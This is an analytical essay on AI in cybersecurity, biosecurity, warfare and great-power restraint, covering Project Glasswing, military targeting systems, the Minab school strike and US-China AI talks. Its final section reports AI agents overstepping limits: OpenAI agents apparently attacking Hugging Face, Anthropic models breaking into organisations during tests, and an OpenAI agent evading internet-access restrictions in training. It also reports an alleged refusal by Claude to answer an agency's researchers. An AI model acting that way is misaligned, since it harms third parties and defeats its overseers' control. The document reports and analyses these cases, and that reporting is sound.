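Bruce Schneier, a security expert, questioned Anthropic's figures in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security), writing that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that something about the data seemed "fishy". He also rejects the claim that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared Anthropic's own records in September and found that the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while the detailed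 list showed 202 as fixed and another 245 as withdrawn. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone could repeat his comparison.

Garrity also found that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% of them that way. Overworked maintainers need to know which flaws to repair first, and a tool that rates nearly all of them as serious doesn't help them choose. Outside security firms confirmed that 94% of the findings they reviewed were real, but that figure includes flaws in parts of a program that an attacker can't normally reach. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five reports and accepted one as a real security flaw.

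The turning point in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model may be close for Firefox, whose developers can repair their own code and send updates to users. It looks far away for much open-source software, where the known repair rate is 12%, well below the 50% that defenders need in the worked example.

Early access gives defenders a little time. AISI found in July 2026 that recent open models, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Defenders may therefore have about half a year before attackers can use a similar model without restrictions, but they have a backlog of several years. Anthropic has responded by widening access and, it says, by moving its support from finding flaws towards "disclosing, fixing, and deploying patched software".

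Counts of flaws don't show how much people lose to attackers. Project Glasswing's update gives one example of a prevented loss, in which a bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. To measure AI's overall effect, researchers would need to compare losses before and after its spread, and separate its effect from those of other influences on crime, such as the growth of online banking. They would also have to include the cost of defence, because higher security spending could offset the savings from fewer thefts.

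### What AI did for novices in a laboratory

AI models score well on written biology tests, and many people worry that they could teach beginners to make dangerous viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory, using harmless work as a substitute. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks, three of which formed the core of the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet only.

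Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference far too small to suggest that AI made people perform worse. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, although chance could still explain the gap. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers recorded.

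Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with anything from about a quarter fewer successes with AI to more than two and a half times as many.

The interval is wide because so few people finished. Experts had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the sequence. At the success rates that occurred, the study had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI doubled people's odds of finishing.

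Judging by the participants' records, the help may have been so limited partly because the models often got genetic sequences and materials wrong, and beginners couldn't recognise the mistakes. Both groups found YouTube more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. This fits the weak-link model of production, since better advice adds little when the difficulty is manual skill.

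The trial doesn't give an upper limit on the danger. It took place between June and August 2025, and newer models make fewer errors. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, so more practised users might have got more help. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

Developers have since become more worried, but about well-resourced groups rather than beginners. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This doesn't contradict Hong's result, because an experienced team can spot a wrong sequence that a beginner would accept, so the same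 advice helps it more. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and there seems to be no published laboratory trial with 2026 models to compare its judgement with.

### Why bodies are harder to repair than code

Many writers think biology currently favours attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that cures for engineered diseases would lag behind the diseases themselves, and notes that many existing viruses still have no cure. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) adds that even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. A software defender with the better tool can find flaws before an attacker does, whereas a defender in biology may be unable to treat an agent even after identifying it exactly.

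A programmer can test a repair on a thousand copies of a program, undo it if it fails, and send it to every user overnight, whereas a doctor can't copy a patient and often can't undo a treatment. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and researchers designed a vaccine against it within days. British and American regulators didn't authorise the first vaccines until December, because researchers had to test them on volunteers and wait to see who became ill. Factories also had to make each dose, nurses had to inject it, and some people refused vaccination.

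If cases in an epidemic double every week and nothing else slows them, a ten-week delay in a vaccine means about a thousand times as many cases by the time it arrives. AI can shorten vaccine design, but design took only days in 2020.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis of missiles shows how growth on both sides can keep helping the attacker and never start to favour the defender. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying the missile it aims at, then on average two of ten missiles get past ten interceptors, and twenty of a hundred get past a hundred. Garfinkel and Dafoe didn't analyse attacks with disease, but medicine could be similar if each new disease needs its own treatment and some treatments fail.

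None of this makes an attack easy to carry out. Most of Hong's volunteers failed even with harmless materials and a fully equipped laboratory. The trial is evidence about how hard it is to become an attacker, while the argument about slow cures concerns what happens after somebody succeeds. The worst case in biology can therefore be terrible even if very few people are capable of an attack.

Stopping attackers early is an attractive defence. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, and AI developers can leave dangerous data out of training. AISI reported in October 2026 that leaving out such data worked well for open protein models, but that the protection might not last if someone trained the model further.

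### Developing protection first

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. He thought governments and researchers should focus on this rather than on whether to stop technology. The order of inventions matters even if all of them eventually arrive, so he wanted defences against nanotechnology, for example, to be in place before many countries could use it as a weapon. Bostrom later added the vulnerable world hypothesis, that some invention may make civilisation very easy to destroy.

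Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related approach, defensive acceleration (d/acc), in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. It puts more weight on speeding up protection than on slowing anything down. Buterin prefers defences that people can use without handing power to a central authority, such as secure software and cleaner indoor air. Government surveillance of everyone might also stop attackers, but it would leave citizens needing protection from the government.

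One objection is that attackers can also learn from defensive tools and research, such as flaw-finding software or a study of which mutations defeat a vaccine. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) compares how much a piece of knowledge helps each side. It cites the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argues that publishing software code helps defenders more, because flaws are hard to keep secret and other programmers can help to repair them. By contrast, an army that published the location of its landmines would learn little in return. Swire's argument depends on somebody making the repairs, which open-source maintainers now struggle to do.

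The objection applies much less to some defences than to others. Many modern programming languages automatically check the length of incoming data, which stops an overlong message from overwriting the computer's memory. An intruder gains nothing by learning that a program uses such a language. Ventilation and masks work against airborne viruses that nobody has identified yet, and using them doesn't teach anyone to make a virus. People can also put them in place in advance, which avoids the delay of designing a cure. Tools that find flaws are riskier to spread than tools that repair or prevent them, and the backlog of unpatched flaws suggests that defenders most need help with repair.

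Defence can cause trouble between states even if attackers learn nothing from it, since rivals may see a reliable missile shield as a threat. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states and finds that people are best off when defence has a large advantage and worst off when attack has a moderate one. In the moderate case, states arm heavily to deter each other, and the wars that do happen are large. A large advantage for attackers makes war more likely but also shorter and less destructive. A defensive invention that only reduced the attackers' advantage from large to moderate could therefore leave people worse off. The model describes armies, however, and nothing suggests that making biological attacks easier would make them less destructive.

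Money is also an obstacle. A firm that pays to secure an open-source program protects every other user, including its competitors, and the owner of a bus station earns nothing by cleaning its air to prevent infections. If Lent is right that investors develop what is profitable, they will neglect these defences unless governments or charities pay for them.

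## AI in current wars and military planning

Governments pay for AI that helps them fight. Armies use it mainly to find and rank targets, and sometimes to steer a weapon in the last moments of its flight. Its effect is hard to judge because armies keep their records secret, companies advertise their products, and the officers who talk to journalists usually do so anonymously.

### Ukraine and Gaza

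*Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Belfer Center paper by a Harvard study group, describes how Ukraine used software from the American company Palantir to combine commercial satellite images with secret intelligence. It credits the software with helping long-range strikes during the recapture of Kherson in 2022. Ukraine had also received accurate American rockets that summer, and the paper doesn't try to separate their effect from the software's.

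The evidence is better for small attack drones. A pilot normally steers one by radio, and jamming often cuts the link as the drone nears its target. With AI guidance, the pilot picks the target on a screen and the software follows its image until impact. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that this raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs between one and two drones per hit instead of almost seven. Bondar relied largely on people inside the Ukrainian effort, not on a controlled trial, and the figures don't cover harm to civilians.

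Israel has used a system called Gospel to recommend buildings and other sites to attack in Gaza. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army used to find 50 targets in Gaza in a year, and that its new system had produced 100 in a day. This is an official's own comparison of a normal year with a day of war, so it exaggerates what AI added. But it suggests that the army could find targets much faster than before.

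A second system, Lavender, rates people. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews in +972 Magazine with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that a check had found errors in about 10% of cases, and that officers often spent only 20 seconds on a name, mostly to confirm that the person was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examined each target independently.

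Both accounts include a human step between Lavender's list and the bombing, but they disagree about what the person did. The officers also said that commanders had accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a junior militant. If so, people chose that limit, and attacks under it would have killed many civilians even if the list had been drawn up by hand. The death toll in Gaza therefore doesn't measure how much harm Lavender added.

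### Iran and the school in Minab

The United States began an air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven, but accounts of its role conflict. The Decoder cites reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest.

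That day, two American Tomahawk missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. At first nobody could say in public whether AI had played a part. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* noted that the military had not necessarily used Maven with Claude for this attack.

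*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gave a fuller account in September, based on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. The officials said the military had entered the site into Maven labelled as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and that Maven's output listed it as a recommended target for the first day.

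The label was years out of date. By 2017 walls separated the school from the military compound next to it, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it isn't responsible for the underlying data. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site.

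The evidence that AI helped to put the school on the list comes from anonymous officials. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) give the same account, but both rely on Bloomberg's original reporting, so they don't confirm it independently. None of these reports claims that software ordered the attack. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people make the final decisions about what to strike.

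The wrong label might have misled human planners too. In August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul after a misidentification. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI in Minab turned faulty intelligence into a decision faster and with fewer chances to verify it, though AI may not have created the faulty intelligence. The claim about speed is well supported, since the officials said Maven did in minutes much of the listing work that used to take hours.

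But listing targets faster did not require checking them less. A half-hour human review of each of 1,000 targets would have taken 500 hours, which 63 people could have finished in one eight-hour shift. The administration wanted an overwhelming first day and had cut the staff who might have done such a review. An automated check might have saved the school. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that rechecks intelligence for signs that a target is unsuitable, and it has already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work who spoke to the Los Angeles Times.

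### More accurate strikes, and more of them

The Belfer group sets out the case that AI will reduce harm. Better image recognition should lead to fewer mistaken targets. Sensors can track movement around a site, detect civilians who are only passing through, recognise the symbols that mark hospitals and aid depots, and pause an attack. A tired analyst may miss these movements, civilians and symbols.

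Some of this argument depends on whether AI improves the aiming of weapons or the choice of targets. The missiles in Minab evidently landed where their planners aimed them, but accurate aim makes the harm worse if the planners have chosen a school. Ukrainian drone guidance improves aim, whereas Maven and Lavender affect the choice of targets.

The counterargument is that armies attack more targets when targets become easier to find. The hypothetical figures below show how AI could make each choice of target more reliable and still increase the number of mistakes.

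| | Targets attacked | Share chosen wrongly | Wrong targets attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choose | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| AI helps, number of attacks unchanged | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| AI helps, ten times as many attacks | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |

When the number of attacks rises, the error rate has to fall by the same factor to keep the number of mistakes constant. A war resembles one or the other of the last two rows depending on what limited attacks before AI. If an army had plenty of bombs but ran out of known targets, as Kochavi's remark suggests for Gaza, AI removes that limit. If it had more targets than missiles, AI mostly changes which targets it hits. Better drone guidance could also increase the number of hits, an example of Jevons' paradox, because an army that needs fewer drones for each hit can use the rest on other targets.

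Defenders of AI targeting can argue that heavier attacks in the first week may end a war sooner and save lives overall. That is possible, but nobody can observe how long the same war would have lasted without them. None of the comparisons from Ukraine, Gaza or Iran measures civilian deaths with and without AI under the same rules of engagement. The best-supported findings are that AI has sped up target selection and improved the aim of some drones, but it remains unknown whether it has increased or reduced civilian deaths.

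### The decision to fight

Targeting systems mostly affect what an army attacks once a war has begun. *Computer says, “war”?* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways existing AI could enter the earlier decision whether to go to war.

With automated self-defence, a government lets a machine respond to an apparent attack without waiting for a person. The machine might retaliate against a cyberattack, or an underwater drone might fire on another drone it classifies as hostile. Erskine and Miller mention a scenario by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks in which such a drone can't recognise a warning shot. A human captain would probably understand the shot and turn away.

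Rare errors become likely when machines meet often. Suppose the underwater drones of two navies meet 20 times a day, and each meeting has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistaken attack. The chance of at least one such attack within a year is just over 50%. A navy might accept that risk because it is more afraid that the other side's machines will fire first while its own crews are still asking for permission.

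In decision support, AI gives people predictions and recommendations, such as an estimate of whether a rival is about to invade, but people still make the decisions. Erskine and Miller cite the philosopher Karina Vold, who thinks such systems could help commanders by narrowing the options and making up for fatigue and strong emotion. A forecast that an invasion is unlikely could prevent a war.

The forecasts could also confuse a leader. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which often cooperate badly, and Erskine and Miller expect them to use their own AI systems, which may produce conflicting advice. If six agencies consult the same model, their agreement could also mislead a president, who may think he has six independent opinions when he has one. A government that relied on a system it can't explain may be unable to tell its parliament why it went to war.

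Erskine and Miller call direct use of AI in decisions about going to war "imminent and inevitable", because AI is spreading through other kinds of decision-making, states want to match their rivals, and technology companies now sell to the military. They concede that it is still speculative. AI already helps to collect and analyse the intelligence that leaders see, but no war is publicly known to have started because a machine recommended it.

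### When people defer to machines

A promise that a person will decide means little if that person nearly always accepts the machine's recommendation. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's output even when there is reason to doubt it. Erskine and Miller think chatbots may strengthen this bias because their fluent writing gives the impression of judgement.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft and offered them advice from a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew a lot. An introductory course could therefore lead officers to trust AI more without making them better at spotting its errors. But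 the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and soldiers may behave differently.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports an experiment in which 1,345 Dutch civil servants followed advice from an algorithm no more readily than advice from a human expert. A recent scandal, in which an algorithm had helped authorities wrongly accuse families of benefit fraud, may have made them cautious. The result also doesn't rule out that people follow both kinds of advice too readily. For military officers, Erskine and Miller point to an experiment by Paul Lushenko on which features of an AI system affect their trust in it. Officers' stated trust in a system doesn't show whether they would catch its mistakes under pressure.

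Minab suggests a particular kind of overreliance, in which people trust a system to do a task it was never assigned. Suppose analysts working alone notice 80% of outdated labels. They then receive software that they believe checks for such labels, so they become a little less careful and notice only 50%. If the software doesn't check, the share of outdated labels that gets through rises from 20% to 50%, even though the software has made no error. Part of the remedy is for users to know what the system doesn't check and for somebody else to check it.

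### Automated nuclear threats

Governments have mostly pledged to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but they have a strategic reason to break that pledge. A threat to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be disastrous for the side that made it. A leader who hands the launch decision to a machine can no longer back down, which may make the threat more convincing.

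In *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz used survey experiments to present British members of parliament and the public with a crisis in which Russia had invaded Estonia. They found that nuclear threats could seem more credible when an automated system would carry them out than when the decision stayed with people.

Suppose Britain values helping Estonia at 10 units and avoiding a nuclear war at 1,000. It should then intervene only if it thinks doing so has less than a 1% chance of causing nuclear war. If it puts the chance at 0.5% when Russian leaders decide whether to launch, it intervenes. If automating that decision raises the chance to 5%, Britain stays out, and Russia has benefited from the system without using it. But if Britain misjudges the threat and intervenes anyway, nuclear war is ten times as likely as it would be if Russian leaders made the decision.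 A false alarm could also trigger the system when nobody has intervened.

The experiments can't show how a cabinet would act in a real crisis. A rival would also need reason to believe that the machine existed and that nobody could switch it off, which a government may find hard to prove. Still, the result is troubling. Automation can make deterrence work better in theory by committing a state to its threats, which Fearon's rivals could not do with their promises, but it can also make the worst case more likely.

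### What the money measures

Spending figures may offer an easier way to compare productive and conflict capacity. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put world military spending at $2,718 billion in 2024. Companies invested about $252 billion in AI that year, according to Stanford University's AI Index. The Belfer Center cites an estimate that armies spent $9.2 billion on AI in 2023, double the 2022 figure, and will spend $38.8 billion in 2028. On these numbers, civilian investment in AI is more than 25 times military spending on it.

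The ratio doesn't measure whether AI does more for building than for fighting. Armies pay comparatively little for AI partly because companies have already paid to develop it. Claude, for example, began as a commercial product and was later used in Maven, but almost none of its training cost would appear in a military budget. The civilian total also includes company takeovers, which may only change who owns an AI system, and systems that buyers use to defraud or spy on people. Military budgets cover pensions and disaster relief as well as weapons.

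There is no agreed definition of military AI. The Pentagon alone requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, more than the estimated AI spending of all armies three years earlier. Some of that money buys aircraft and boats that contain AI, and accountants could reasonably disagree about how much of it to count as AI spending. Spending also does not track damage, since a cheap program that improves a drone's aim can matter more in a battle than an expensive one that schedules repairs.

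### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Companies can restrict how armies use their AI, but competition discourages them from doing so. Erskine and Miller describe how several firms relaxed their limits. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, though it kept a ban on developing weapons. In February 2025, Google removed from its principles a promise not to build AI for weapons. Meta kept a ban on military uses in its published rules but offered its models to American defence agencies through partners. Google and Meta both justified their decisions by citing a global race for leadership in AI. Erskine and Miller suspect that profit is also a motive, since firms also invoke the race when they lobby against regulation.

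Amodei (2026) writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier AI developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks. But its contracts excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude "for any lawful purpose". Amodei argued that frontier AI was not yet reliable enough for weapons that act without human control. More than 100 Google employees asked their company for similar limits.

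When the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which allows the Pentagon to bar contractors from using the company's products for military work. Courts have disagreed about whether he could do this. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a California court ruled for Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it for speaking publicly. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under another law, which it attributed to the failed negotiations rather than retaliation.

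The government has a serious argument. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and it feared that a refusal during an operation could cost lives. An army can't plan around a tool that might stop working when its maker objects. Many people would also prefer that an elected government set the limits on military AI. Anthropic says that companies have no place in operational decisions and that it objected only to two broad kinds of use.

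Seventeen former security officials have asked the full appeals court to reconsider the Anthropic ruling. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that no company can keep its safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" leads to such a designation. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant one.

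The dispute is direct evidence of pressure from a powerful customer. Competition adds to it, because the Pentagon can more easily punish one supplier if others will do the work. The companies face something like a prisoner's dilemma. If all of them refused to supply fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon would have to accept the limit or build its own models, but each gains a contract by agreeing when the others refuse. Anthropic kept its limits and lost business, so competition doesn't always erase them. A law that applied to every supplier would protect such limits better, because no company would lose a contract by observing them. But it would not bind suppliers in China, and American officials who fear falling behind could cite that to argue against it.

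## The record of restraint and peacemaking between rivals

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how expensive it can be for a company to keep a limit alone. Rivals who limit themselves together have less to lose, provided each can tell whether the others are complying. Governments and AI companies have made several promises of restraint, but few include a way to check compliance or a penalty for cheating.

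### Nuclear launches and autonomous weapons

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said "in some form" that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which has never acknowledged having such weapons.

No inspector can check these pledges, because governments keep their launch systems secret and could automate them without any visible change. No treaty sets a penalty for automating a launch system. None of the seven states is publicly known to have broken its pledge, but a secret breach would leave little evidence.

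The pledge is also easy to keep, since few leaders want a machine that could start a nuclear war against their wishes. The main temptation to break it, which Schwartz and Horowitz studied, is to automate in order to make a nuclear threat more convincing. A state that did this would have to tell its rivals, and so would break its promise publicly. The pledge may therefore discourage such automation a little.

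What counts as human control is less clear. Former Soviet officers have described a system called Perimeter, which would pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. A person would still give the order, but their authority to do so would come from an automatic transfer.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they agreed on 11 principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, but the principles are not legally binding. The talks work by consensus, so any government can block a new text, and both Russia and the United States have opposed a binding treaty. The negotiators had until a review conference in November 2026 to draft the elements of an agreement, and they entered the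 conference without a treaty.

In December 2024, 166 states supported a UN resolution on autonomous weapons and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The vote is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks, because most of the 166 don't build advanced autonomous weapons and would give up little by banning them. The United States, which does build them, is expanding their use. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that in a speech on 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

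### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but held no second round before President Biden left office. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that they held talks again in September 2026 as part of their trade talks. Later that month, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the two governments announced they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both plans.

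The White House gave no date for opening the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House also didn't specify which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still saying that the two countries were establishing the channel, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

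The next exchange was due by November. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that officials had scheduled the next round of the dialogue itself for 27 November, but whether it took place remains unconfirmed.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports specialists' views on how such a channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one trigger could be an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Companies may not notice an incident straight away. OpenAI says it took about a week to find that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

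A warning would be most believable if it came before the victim noticed the intrusion and included what the victim needed to stop it, because a government that had ordered the attack would have little reason to help stop it. An explanation given only after the victim found the intruder would be much less believable, since a deliberate attacker would also claim it was an accident. But a useful warning may reveal how a country's best AI systems work and fail. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

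The presidents appear to have gone further in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first promise is much broader than the second. Some warships have guns that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles because a crew might react too slowly, and only the first promise could forbid this.

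No written statement issued after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) In its own account, China says that the two countries should keep AI under human control but doesn't mention limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

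Even a perfectly kept promise of this kind might change little. Bessent also described the rule as a ban on launching a major operation "without a human being involved". The American attack on Iran would have been allowed under that rule, because commanders ordered it and approved its targets, including the school in Minab. A stricter agreement would have to specify how long a person must spend on each target and what they must check, and commanders would then lose some of the speed they bought the software for.

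The two countries continue to compete where restraint would mean giving up an advantage. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened to retaliate. Bessent said the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition, and that in the AI race the United States "must stay ahead". Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

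### Prisoners or drivers

What could persuade rivals to accept limits that require greater sacrifices depends on the game they are playing. The columnist Andreas Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, begins with the prisoner's dilemma but worries that this comparison is too optimistic, because repeated play can bring stability, as deterrence did during the Cold War. He thinks AI may be more like chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. A driver who swerves alone loses, but if neither swerves they crash. With AI, the crash could mean human extinction and could happen by accident.

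Kluth would like the rivals to play a third game, the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the other goes hungry. The stag stands for benefits such as cures for disease.

| Game | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races | What could lead to restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | Race | Penalties, or the prospect of future dealings |
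| Chicken | Race | Hold back | Fear of the crash |
| Stag hunt | Hold back | Race | Confidence that the rival will hold back |

Chicken is less bleak than Kluth suggests in one respect, because a player who fears that its rival will race has reason to hold back even without an agreement. Suppose a country's payoff is 3 if both hold back, 4 if it races alone, 1 if only its rival races, and −10 if both race. Holding back is then the better choice whenever the rival is more than about 8% likely to race.

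But the game of chicken also rewards a driver who convinces the other that he will never swerve. Trump has said that "whoever wins SI wins", and that the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. He may simply believe this, but such statements still make it embarrassing for him to slow down later and give China less reason to expect him to. He has left himself some room to slow down by saying that he would accept "reasonable" regulations, though not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

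In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) doubts that much restrains the rivals. In June 2026 he described two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and said that only financial and physical constraints limit them. He saw little sign of an arms control agreement. In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (Ferguson, 2026), he argues that AI needs the kind of strategic doctrine and arms control that stabilised the Cold War, and that the world has neither.

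The two governments have agreed to talk since he wrote that, but neither has accepted a limit on the AI it can build, so his judgement of them still holds. His description of the companies looks less accurate, because some have since stopped work they had the money and computers to continue.

### Companies that slowed down

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had written the original rule and judged its own compliance, so it could change the rule and face nothing worse than criticism. The new version offers the least protection in a close race, when the racing model by Armstrong and his co-authors predicts the most danger.

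Anthropic then looked for ways to slow down alongside its rivals. In June it proposed a mechanism to monitor and enforce an optional pause, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July. In September Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for anyone else.

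The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with the essay and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, posted "Dario is right" without making a commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that his company had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

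Outside evaluators could make later promises much easier to check, especially if they can publish their findings without the company's permission. Coordinating the pace is harder because competitors who agree to delay their products may break competition law, so they would probably need a government's approval. The American government doesn't want a slowdown. Gulf News' *US-China rivalry turns AI governance into the new battleground for global power* reports that Trump rejected calls for one because he thinks it would help China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could choose to slow down but Congress should not rush legislation.

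Companies have made larger sacrifices after their own systems misbehaved. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

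In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

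Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI hasn't released a model, but they can't see whether it is training one. The company said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, which leaves the decision to OpenAI. In October it published hundreds of mathematical results from an unreleased model, and readers couldn't tell whether that work came before the pause.

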